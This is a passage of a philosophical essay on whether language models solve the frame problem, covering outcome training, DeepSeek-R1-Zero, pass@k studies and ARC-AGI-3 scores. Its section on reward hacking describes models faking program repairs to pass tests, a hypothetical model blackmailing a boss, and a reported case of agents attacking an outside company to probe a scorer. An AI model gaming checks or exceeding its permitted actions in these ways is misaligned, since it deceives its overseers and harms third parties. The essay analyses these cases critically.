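The general claim is therefore false, but a weaker version survives, in which the people who wrote the stories had to have bodies. They had been cold, hungry and late for school, and a model might have learned nothing useful from writers without such experiences.

*LLMs and the ZPD* defends another version, in which embodiment is less about having a body than about acting in a situation. A chatbot that answers one question hardly acts in a situation, so its success is weak evidence against this view. But Barandiaran and Almendros point out that engineers now use the same kind of network to control robots. If a robot's experience made it much better at picking out what matters than a similar model trained on text, Dreyfus would have been partly right.

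### What one pass through the network costs

Dennett's robots ran out of time because they had to work through implications one by one. A language model produces each token by multiplying the numbers that represent the text by its weights, layer after layer. This takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations for each token, whether the question is about car washes or contract law. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but the size of that part is normally fixed too. Comparing the token with the earlier text takes more operations as the prompt gets longer, but the number doesn't depend on the amount of knowledge stored in the model.

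A tiny memory shows how look-up can take the same time however many facts there are. Each fact has a cue k and an answer v, both lists of three numbers, and the memory adds all the facts together in one 3 × 3 grid:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Suppose that the cue for car washes is (1, 0, 0) and its answer is "take the car", the cue for libraries is (0, 1, 0) and its answer is "take your books", and the cue for short trips is (0, 0, 1) and its answer is "walk". To look something up, one multiplies W by a list q that represents the question:

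Wq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + (k₃·q)v₃

Each answer is weighted by how closely its cue resembles the question. If someone asks how to get to a car wash and q is (0.9, 0, 0.1), "take the car" gets a weight of 0.9 and "walk" gets 0.1. This takes nine multiplications, and it would still take nine after adding a fourth fact, which would change the numbers in W but not how many there are. Dreyfus's objection to Cyc, that every added fact makes the search longer, therefore doesn't apply here.

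The memory's speed has another drawback. Suppose the question mentions that the car wash is only 50 metres away, so that q becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now "walk" gets 0.8 and "take the car" only 0.6, because the question more closely resembles one about a short trip. A fourth fact would also need a cue that overlaps with the others, so its answer would mix with theirs. Real networks have many layers, with steps between them that are not simple multiplication, so they can separate cases that this memory confuses. But they also retrieve by resemblance, and training determines what resembles what. If the inheritance view is right, people's judgments of relevance end up in these learned resemblances.

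A model does check everything in one respect, since attention compares each new token with every earlier token in the prompt that it can draw on, including the irrelevant ones. This is feasible because each comparison is a single dot product. A single pass doesn't write out the consequences of a plan and label them as relevant or irrelevant, so it avoids the problem that stalled Dennett's last robot. It can still make the first robot's mistake, because one pass may fail to combine the facts that the bomb is on the wagon and that the wagon is about to move.

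### When to stop thinking

Models can combine such facts by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers now train many of them to do this at length. Each token of reasoning requires another pass, and fixing the amount of computation per pass does not limit the number of passes. A model could use all of them on something irrelevant, such as working out how often the wagon's wheels will turn.

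At every step, the model also gives some probability to a token that ends the reasoning. If this probability were always 1 in 1,000, the reasoning would average 1,000 tokens for easy and hard questions alike. To stop at the right time, the model has to make ending more probable once further steps would no longer improve the answer, which is a judgment of relevance about its own thinking. A token cap prevents endless reasoning, but it applies whether or not the next step would be useful.

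Outcome training doesn't automatically teach this judgment, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 200 tokens or 20,000. Developers can subtract, say, 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens, which leaves the short answer with a reward of 0.998 and the long one with 0.80. But the developers are then deciding how much time matters, and it matters much more than usual in a room with a bomb.

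Longer reasoning doesn't reliably produce better answers either. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o about small simulated worlds after a series of actions. Telling it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy at tracking the state of a world of crates and hoists from 73.7% to 39.5%, but raised its accuracy on questions about effects in a world of drivers and trucks from 81% to 91%. Wu and Liu did not report how long the reasoning was, so the drop may have come from bad steps rather than too many.

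Shakeri sees a link between deliberation and caring. He cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who described patients with damage to the front of the brain, to whom nothing matters and who deliberate without end. Sutskever compares emotion to what reinforcement learning calls a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given point. Shakeri grants that a value function can narrow a search as emotion does, but says it lacks the basis that emotion has in people, who fear a cliff because they can die. This is a large concession, because if a learned estimate can cut deliberation short, caring isn't necessary for that, even if it helps people notice when a decision has become urgent.

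In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) complain of nearly the opposite, that a transformer cannot suspend judgment and must always continue. They overstate this, since a model can end its text or write that it doesn't know, but they are right that nothing in the architecture makes it do so when it should.

### Two direct tests

Oka's city test, in which a model sorts ten facts by their relevance to a walk to the library, is the closest thing to a direct test of the frame problem in language models. Each of the 13 models answered five times in fresh sessions. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria worth 10 points each, without seeing which model had written them. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The open models, with about 1 to 4 billion weights, reached 28.0 at best, and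 one scored zero every time.

Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to be able to answer the frame problem. The scores are weak support for this, partly because GPT-4o also graded its own answers. Only one of the six criteria was about picking out relevant information, and there was no answer key. The grader had to judge whether the suddenly flashing windows of a distant building mattered, and it criticised GPT-4o for treating them differently from one trial to the next. If models inherit their sense of relevance from much the same text, a high score may show only that two of them agree. The grading also looks inconsistent. Oka describes the answers of Phi-3, a small model, and a compressed version of it as the same in superficial content, yet one got 28 points and the other 19.

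A more informative result is that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights averaged 5.4 points after pretraining alone and 27.8 after further training to follow instructions. Some of this gain probably came just from the model now answering the question. But the gain also fits the view that models get their sense of relevance partly from examples of what people want from an answer, as well as from human text in general.

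Wu and Liu studied a problem closer to the logicians' problem. They took questions from three benchmarks about stacking blocks, moving crates and similar tasks, with sequences of up to 19 actions. Their method, ProRAC, has a model extract the starting state and the actions, then carry out one action per call, restating the condition of every object each time. Each of these calls includes a description of what every action requires and does. Finally, the model compares the result with the question. On one type of task, ProRAC raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about effects from 45.5% to 91.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2% to 100%.

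When they read through the wrong answers, Wu and Liu found that the mistakes matched three classical problems:

- The frame problem: the condition of an object changed in the model's account although the action had nothing to do with it, or stayed the same when it should have changed.
- The ramification problem, which concerns the indirect effects of actions: a model moved a block from the top of another one to the table, but did not register that the lower block was now free.
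- The qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything an action depends on: a model overlooked that the stated conditions were met, or invented extra ones.

Wu and Liu conclude that these problems are still serious obstacles for language models, though the names of the problems fit the models' mistakes only loosely. Logicians wanted a compact way to state that most things stay the same, whereas a model that loses track of a crate may simply have made a slip. The missed side effects are more interesting because Dennett's first robot made the same kind of mistake. Wu and Liu don't say how common each type of mistake was. They also corrected the wrong labels they noticed in one of the benchmarks, but didn't check every question.

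ProRAC's method is also relevant to the broad problem. It restates every object after every action, which is possible only because these worlds are small, and nobody could do it for a real city. In a world whose description lists all the connections between places, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the state from 80% to 53.3%, and Wu and Liu suspect that the long list was the cause.

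Dreyfus would also have objected that neither success nor failure in a world of blocks tells us much about common sense. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he complained that such a world separates language from its human context and so turns communication into "a manageable game".

Neither study includes a model from 2026. The best evidence on newer models is still the car-wash question, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well with short instructions but badly when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt.

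### Generalising without human needs

Dreyfus also expected that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our concerns, and later that it would have to have something like our bodies and needs. The stronger form of this forecast has failed for familiar subjects, since models respond sensibly to many new questions about grief, contracts and children's stories without having any needs. The weaker form, that a network must respond to the features that matter to people, has proved fairly accurate, because human writing, unlike the army's photographs of tanks, is full of those features.

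But generalising as people do would also mean making similar mistakes, and there is little evidence about whether models do. A person who moves a crate rarely believes that another crate has moved too. However, people do lose track over 19 moves, and neither Oka nor Wu and Liu gave their tasks to people. The car-wash question, which most people got right and most models got wrong, is only a single example.

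Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, are more favourable to Dreyfus and conclude that AI has not completely disproved his claims. They admit that common sense has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to say when a machine has it. Much of their evidence comes from voice assistants, medical systems and self-driving cars, many of which follow rules that experts supplied. Their most useful suggestion is that people can reinterpret a rule when they meet something unfamiliar. A language model's success with ordinary requests doesn't show whether it can do this, so Dreyfus's forecast remains undecided for unfamiliar tasks.

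### Computing relevance without caring about it

The last claim, that there is no understanding without caring, is more Haugeland's than Dreyfus's, and the success of language models neither supports nor refutes it. Shakeri accepts that language models have succeeded but still defends the claim. He thinks Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, but that the philosophical problem has only moved from logic to geometry, because the model now calculates how close things are instead of following rules about them.

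Shakeri also distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can assign one interpretation of a situation a probability of 60% and another 40%, but he thinks some situations call for commitment, which only a being with something at stake can give. One of his examples is a medical triage program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. The program does what its designers asked for and can't consider whether it should. He grants that companies and bureaucracies behave this way too, but he says a manager inside one may feel that something is wrong.

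Shakeri calls the lack of care "genuinely explanatory", though he says he isn't offering a rival to the usual technical causes. But presumably none of Oka's 13 models cared about getting anyone to the library, and their average scores still ranged from 0 to 53.6. A lack of care common to all of them can't explain why some were so much more competent than others.

The triage example is also about a program with a single target. A language model was trained on many complaints about hospitals that put money first, and it might well object if someone asked it to design such a program. If models objected reliably, even in cases where nobody had trained them to, Shakeri would have to give up the claim that only a being that cares can question a goal. He could still say that the objection is borrowed and means nothing to the model, and nothing the model said would refute that.

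### Solved, sidestepped or already solved

People who agree that models often find what is relevant interpret what happened to the frame problem in at least three ways. Oka leans towards saying that the best models are starting to solve it. Heylighen thinks they sidestep it. Martin and Williams's account of Deep Blue suggests that people had already solved it, case by case, and left the solutions in what they wrote. Ackermann and Emanuilov similarly hold that models draw on the "sediment" of human life in language.

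The last two readings are compatible, because a model can avoid the search by relying on resemblance and can have learned from people which resemblances matter. Both readings conflict with the claim that models have a general ability to work out what a goal requires.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's test of this is not very helpful. They say that a model may explain how Aristotle learned from Galileo, who lived some 1,900 years later, because the two names occur in similar texts. They concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to later training and other aids, which in their view only mask the problem. If every success counts as masking the problem, no result could count against their view. In another example, "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close", a model supposedly has to guess what was too close, but the candle and the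 cup were too close to each other, so either answer is right.

A better test would change the training text. Researchers could train two models on an open collection such as the one used for Olmo 3, but remove everything about washing cars from one model's copy while keeping the text about cars, water, dirt and short walks. If models depend on precedent, the model trained without car washes should tell people to walk much more often than the other. If models have learned to work out what a goal requires, it should do about as well. The researchers would also have to decide whether to remove texts about taking a dog to the groomer or a bicycle to the repair shop, since a model could learn much the same thing from them.

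One could test whether models solve the problem or go by resemblance by keeping the deciding fact in the prompt and adding more and more facts that look relevant but aren't. A system that works out what the goal requires should hardly be affected, while one that goes by resemblance should get worse, and faster the more closely the added facts resemble the question. Sonnet 4.6's trouble with long prompts suggests that it goes by resemblance, but those prompts differed in many ways besides the number of distractions.

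## Whether training on outcomes gives models a source of relevance of their own

A model that judges relevance by resemblance still has to learn which resemblances matter, and it learns this from people in pretraining and preference training. Outcome training may be different, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to a result that passes a check, even if nobody has noticed what that was.

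A good text predictor brings up the medical history of the man with chest pain only 9% of the time, even if that history should decide his treatment. If developers have the model propose a treatment 16 times and reward the proposals that match what turned out to help him, one or two will probably take his history into account (16 × 0.09 ≈ 1.4). If only those are rewarded, training makes such proposals more probable. After enough patients, the model might use the history nearly every time, correctly treating as relevant what the writers usually left out.

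A model that learned what is relevant from training on outcomes would be a counterexample to the origin claim, that models get their judgments of relevance from people. This is hard to establish for language models, but it has happened in a program that plays board games.

### Board games without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started with random weights and the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess), and learned by playing against itself. For each position, its network gave every legal move a probability and estimated who would win. A search used these numbers to decide which continuations to examine. After each game, training moved the estimates towards the actual result and the probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured.

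Go allows a comparison between learning from outcomes and learning from human play. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found good rules of thumb for Go, so DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo first learned from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play and easily beat it. AlphaZero, which used one design for chess, shogi and Go, was slightly stronger still. So a program that had never seen which moves people consider learned to choose better moves than one that had.

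AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, even though it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero did far more calculation on each position, so it didn't necessarily do less work. But it had learned to ignore most possible positions without first checking each one, which Dennett's last robot could not do.

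AlphaZero refutes the general idea that a machine can judge relevance only by borrowing people's judgments. It also did not need stakes to judge relevance, since losing a game did it no harm. But it does not refute Jaeger's claim about large worlds, because a board game is a small world in his sense, and people supplied the rules and made winning the goal.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can't start learning from outcomes with random weights. Games between players who move at random still end, and some have a winner, so AlphaZero had results to learn from immediately. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. It needs pretraining on human text before it can succeed often enough to learn from its successes.

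### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to find out how much outcome training could add to pretraining with little else in between. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, its researchers took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers. They suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They trained the new model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as follows:

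1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, coding or logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers.
2. It produces 16 responses.
3. A program checks them. It compares the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns one reward, and using the markers properly earns another.
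4. Training compares each reward r with the average of the 16, as in the version described earlier, and divides the difference by their standard deviation. The result is the response's score, A = (r − mean) / std.
5. Training raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its score, within limits on how far the model can move at once.

Each training step covered 32 problems, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps.

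Leaving aside the reward for the markers, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it scores about 3.87. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but it doesn't reinforce an approach that the model never tries.

Every token in a response gets the same score, so an idle remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many problems, the idle remark will appear about as often in wrong solutions as in correct ones, so the effects of training on it will roughly cancel out. The useful step will appear mostly in correct solutions, so the model can learn which steps are relevant without anyone marking them.

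R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's. The model's responses also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) correctly describes such behaviours as arising spontaneously instead of being pre-programmed, but a model can inherit behaviour that nobody programmed. People write "wait" when they notice a mistake, and the pretraining text presumably contained many examples.

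R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. This habit is less impressive, but it is better evidence that outcome training can depart from human concerns, because it bothers readers but did not affect the reward. When DeepSeek built the more polished R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, and performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the more readable text.

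### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's higher scores don't show whether it learned to solve new kinds of problems or just became more reliable at what V3-Base could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities in other models by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

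pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If outcome training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original even when both have many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found the opposite. For a model with 7 billion weights, the shares of its training problems that it solved were:

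| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that it had not trained on, the model's score rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256 attempts. This can happen if training makes a model much better at problems it often solves and makes it give up approaches that rarely work. For example, a model might solve one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time afterward. Its average would be much higher, but it would no longer solve the second problem.

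On the AIME, one model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before outcome training. After training, it solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the original model had not solved. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematical problems and found at least one sound solution for most of the problems, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' successes. They also cite several studies in which models reviewed their own reasoning before any outcome training.

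They conclude that these models' abilities come from pretraining and are limited by it. They call what a model learned from text a "double-edged sword" because it makes sensible answers likely enough to earn rewards, but almost anything very different from those answers is nonsense and earns nothing. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve, but for the origin claim this is still inheritance, from the stronger model.

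The study was limited to models with at most 32 billion weights, and most of the training lasted a few hundred steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the original model's if the training follows a curriculum.

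A curriculum that starts with easier problems could help a model learn from harder ones. In an invented example, a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of 16 responses has only a 0.16% chance of containing a success. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate on the hard problem to one in 20, the chance rises to 56%, and the model can start learning from that problem too. But the model still has to solve the easier problems sometimes, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

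Results from small models in early 2025 can't settle the dispute for the systems of 2026. A model's proof of a result that nobody had managed to prove would be better evidence of a new ability than a higher score on competition problems.

Who is right matters less for relevance, because judging relevance largely means choosing among things one could consider. A model that takes the right approach once in 100 attempts may have learned the approach from human text, but it has not learned to choose it here. If outcome training raises that to 90 times in 100, the model's judgment has changed without any writer or rater telling it how. So even if Yue and colleagues are right, the model inherits only the options, and its choice among them comes partly from outcomes. The origin claim is then too strong for tasks whose results a program can check.

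To find out what a model has learned to treat as relevant, it is safer to change a fact in the question and see whether the answer changes than to rely on the model's written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) warns that this reasoning may not be what produces the answer.

### Who sets the reward

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts rewards for correct answers with rewards for matching people's subjective preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other results that a program can check, including whether a proof is valid, the share of tests that code passes and the score in a simulator. Developers don't need anyone's opinion of each answer for this kind of training, but they must still decide which results to reward. A program could just as easily check whether a proof contains an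 even number of commas, and a model could learn to write such proofs. Developers reward valid proofs because people want to know which theorems are true.

A model trained on outcomes still gets its sense of which results matter from people, through a measure instead of a text. However, people do not decide what is relevant to achieving those results. A programmer may want a program to run faster, but whether a particular change makes it faster depends on the computer. Outcome training can teach a model facts about what works that no programmer has noticed.

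Much of what people want from a model has no such check, so developers still depend on judgments that come from people, directly or through other models. DeepSeek used reward models to train R1 on general requests, and it trained the reward model for helpfulness on another model's choices between pairs of answers. The final stage of training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them could teach R1 to get high scores without giving better answers.

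### Whether reward is a stake

Training on rewards might give a model something at stake, not just a goal borrowed from people. Heylighen compares reinforcement learning to natural selection, using the psychologist B. F. Skinner's phrase "selection by consequences". Successful responses become more common, as well-adapted animals do, and unsuccessful ones disappear. Animals came to have needs through selection, so one could argue that a model in training has a stake too, because its ways of responding last only if they earn rewards.

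Heylighen does not conclude that models have a source of relevance of their own. He says that when a user writes a prompt, the model itself "is not affected by the situation", because it has no self-maintaining process that the prompt could disturb or support. An enactivist can make the same argument about training, since the model has no precarious existence that failure could threaten.

Training affects a model by changing its weights, but a change isn't necessarily a harm, and success changes the weights as well as failure. When all 16 attempts fail, the weights stay almost the same, because equal rewards give the model nothing to learn from. Complete failure therefore doesn't endanger the model as failing to find food 16 times would endanger an animal. Once developers have released a model and fixed its weights, failing a user doesn't change them either.

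The comparison with natural selection also confuses the model with its responses. An animal that eats a poisonous berry dies, but a model that gives a wrong answer goes on to the next problem, and only that kind of answer becomes rarer. The model is more like a person losing a habit. The loss can be good for the person, and nobody thinks it is bad for the habit. Barandiaran and Almendros believe that habits can support an identity with its own norms, but they mean habits that sustain one another, and in a model's training the training program determines which ones last.

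So the argument that reward gives a model something at stake fails for present training methods, though it might succeed for a machine that lost something it needed whenever it failed. A machine can judge relevance without having anything at stake, as AlphaZero shows.

### Reward hacking and inherited values

A reward can also teach a model to attend to the wrong things. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Heylighen compares it to teachers drilling their pupils for a particular exam instead of helping them understand the subject.

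Suppose a model has to repair a program and is scored by a set of tests. Three of its 16 attempts repair the program, one passes only by making the program return the answers the tests expect, and the other 12 fail. DeepSeek's formula gives the fake repair the same score as the real ones, 1.73. If faking is easier, the model may come to do it more and more. Outcome training would then have led it to treat the contents of the tests as highly relevant, which serves neither the developer nor the user, who only wanted a program that works.

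Heylighen expects the values that models inherit to keep them from using harmful means, as in his example of the paperclip factory. But he acknowledges that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, so developers have to train models not to do such things. He also warns that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage reward hacking.

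METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents in a security test attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, seemingly to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents did this although they recognised that it was outside their task.

This counts against any strong version of Heylighen's prediction. The agents noticed the relevant fact, that the attack was out of bounds, but went ahead anyway. A model can therefore inherit knowledge of a limit without being inclined to obey it, and a filter that brings up the right considerations may still fail to prevent harmful actions.

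However, the incident doesn't show that inherited values have no effect, since it doesn't show how often they do stop a model. It also doesn't show that outcome training overrode them, which would require comparing the same model with and without such training. And the agents may have got even this idea from people. People rarely suggest making paperclips out of human flesh, but they often write about people who cheat in tests and break into computers. If a model's filter selects what is plausible, harmful steps that people often take will pass it.

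Heylighen could answer that agents trying to beat a test fall under his own exception for systems that maximise a measure. That may be right, but the exception would then be broad. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training on checkable results became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. His prediction would be least reliable for the models that had the most training of this kind.

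## What happens when the task is new but the goal is given

Training on outcomes can teach a model what matters in tasks that developers thought to set. Users will eventually ask for something that neither the developers nor the writers of the training text foresaw, and according to the boundary claim, borrowed relevance fails in those cases. The claim is easier to test when the goal is given, because the goal provides a standard for judging the answer.

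Every task resembles some earlier one in some way, so tasks differ in how much precedent they have. A task can be new in at least three ways.

Some new tasks are familiar problems with one decisive detail changed. Many people have written about the original problem, but what they wrote draws attention to the wrong features of the new one. Other tasks combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, a player may know what keys do and how guards patrol, but still have to work out that fetching the key now will bring the guard to the door. Others take place in a setting unlike anything people have written about, so one has to try things and watch what happens.

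The boundary claim is mainly about unfamiliar settings, where the solver has too little precedent. Altered problems test something slightly different, because the solver has too much precedent.

### Borrowed mistakes and ordinary difficulty

A model can fail at a new task simply because the task is hard. If it fails because it borrowed its sense of relevance from human text and users, we would expect it to attend to what mattered in the familiar case.

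In the puzzle of the three missionaries and three cannibals, the boat normally holds two people. If it holds six, everyone can cross at once. A solver who relies on the familiar version will still give its eleven crossings and keep checking whether cannibals outnumber missionaries on each bank, which no longer matters. The altered puzzle is easier than the original, so difficulty can't explain the mistake.

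Rewording the puzzle gives a second check. If a model takes six hikers across in one trip but needs eleven trips for the missionaries and cannibals, the familiar story is causing the error. A model that loses track of a crate after 19 moves will probably make the same mistake whatever the crate is called, and its wrong answers won't all match the right answer to some other problem.

### Familiar problems with one change

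Early chatbots made many mistakes that look borrowed from human text. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is her son. In 2024, some chatbots still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother even when the question said that the surgeon was his father.

In the same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the models' performance by up to 65%. The numbers in a school problem are normally needed for the answer, so the models were probably following a habit of using every number, which works in most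 of the problems people write.

The car-wash question is another example, since it changes one thing about the ordinary choice between walking and driving a short way. The models treated the errand much like a trip to the coffee shop, which fits what we would expect if their sense of relevance is borrowed. But many people made the same mistake. Adults did better than models on the teapot problem, though the models tested were all from 2023 or earlier.

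Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more recent model, answered the car-wash question well or badly depending on the prompt. Good answers are becoming harder to interpret because people have discussed the question so widely that a later model may have learned the answer from those discussions. Researchers therefore have to keep inventing new alterations, since later models may learn the answers to the current ones too.

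### New combinations of familiar parts

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to avoid this by using puzzles that nobody has published. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of these tests, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Two people who tried its private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

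ARC-AGI-2 was designed to test what the survey calls "compositional complexity", meaning that a solver has to combine several rules. In an invented example, shapes with a hole turn red, shapes without one slide to the wall, and a shape that hits a red one stops there. Each rule is easy to spot alone, but a solver needs the first rule to tell which shapes matter to the third.

The winning entry in the 2024 competition scored 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. Combining rules was apparently harder for such systems, although a puzzle with more rules also takes more steps, so this could be ordinary difficulty. These entries ran under limits on computing power, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest models, even those of the time.

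The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is also less strict than it sounds. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it, so a task could count as solvable even if eight out of ten people failed it.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, provides better evidence about recent models. *Schema* (2026), which tests a system that learns such games by writing programs, explains that successive levels recombine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. A player who learned only what each object does would get stuck on the later levels, which count for more in the score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests new combinations as well as unfamiliar settings.

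### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made up of games, each shown as a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The goal is given only in the sense that the designers have fixed it, and nobody tells the player what it is or what the rules are. The player has to find out which shapes respond to which actions, which are decoration, and what completes a level.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed on their first attempt, and it penalizes extra actions quadratically. If people took 20 actions and a model took 60, the model gets (20/60)², or one ninth, of the credit for that level. In a game with five levels weighted from 1 to 5, the weights add up to 15. A model that finished only the first level, in three times the human number of actions, would score 1/9 × 1/15, or about 0.7%.

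When ARC Prize (2026) launched the tests, it announced scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. After rescoring, the best model at the time scored 0.50%. So these models may have worked out a little of what was going on, but they were far behind people.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better six months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both come from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations and does not release. The amount of reasoning that the testers allowed also affected the score:

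| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can retain. In the standard one, the model carries forward the notes it writes and loses any reasoning it leaves out of them. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

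TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. The same kind of help had already made a large difference to Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six levels.

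The lower score may reflect more than a memory problem. To write useful notes, a model has to decide what will matter later in a game whose rules it hasn't fully worked out, which is a form of the frame problem. Astra's 62.7% may therefore be the better measure of how well it picks out what is relevant by itself. But a person playing the game doesn't have to rebuild their understanding from notes after every move, so the adapter may be closer to how people play.

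Some of Astra's notes show how selective it can be. In one game, it reduced a grid of 4,096 cells to the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player was facing and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. In another, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and the order in which to change them. Nobody had told it that these were the things to track. (Notes don't always reveal what determines a model's actions, but in the standard harness they are what the model has to work from.)

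### Comparing the games with human play

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models could finish the games. But it found that once a frontier model works out the mechanics, it usually needs about as few actions as a person does. This is evidence against the idea that models finish the games only by trying everything. The number of actions doesn't measure thinking, though, since a model can consider many possibilities before it makes a move. ARC Prize paid the people $5 for each game they completed, so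 they had a small stake in the result, while Astra had none.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) offers a way to examine how players reach their scores. The researchers asked people to think aloud while playing the games and matched what they said with their actions. They also collected runs by language models and marked what led a player to notice a mechanism, what each action was for, and where the player made and corrected mistakes. Such records could reveal a borrowed mistake, such as repeatedly collecting objects that look like coins but do nothing, even in a game the player eventually won.

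The games may not be entirely unfamiliar to language models. ARC Prize describes one as a maze with guards and moving patrols, and people have written a lot about such games. A model trained on that writing has learned that guards are usually dangerous and that mazes have exits. The designers also calibrated the difficulty on people, so the test is unlikely to include a game whose important features no human would notice. Human hunches about what matters are likely to be useful in games that humans can solve, even if the exact rules are new.

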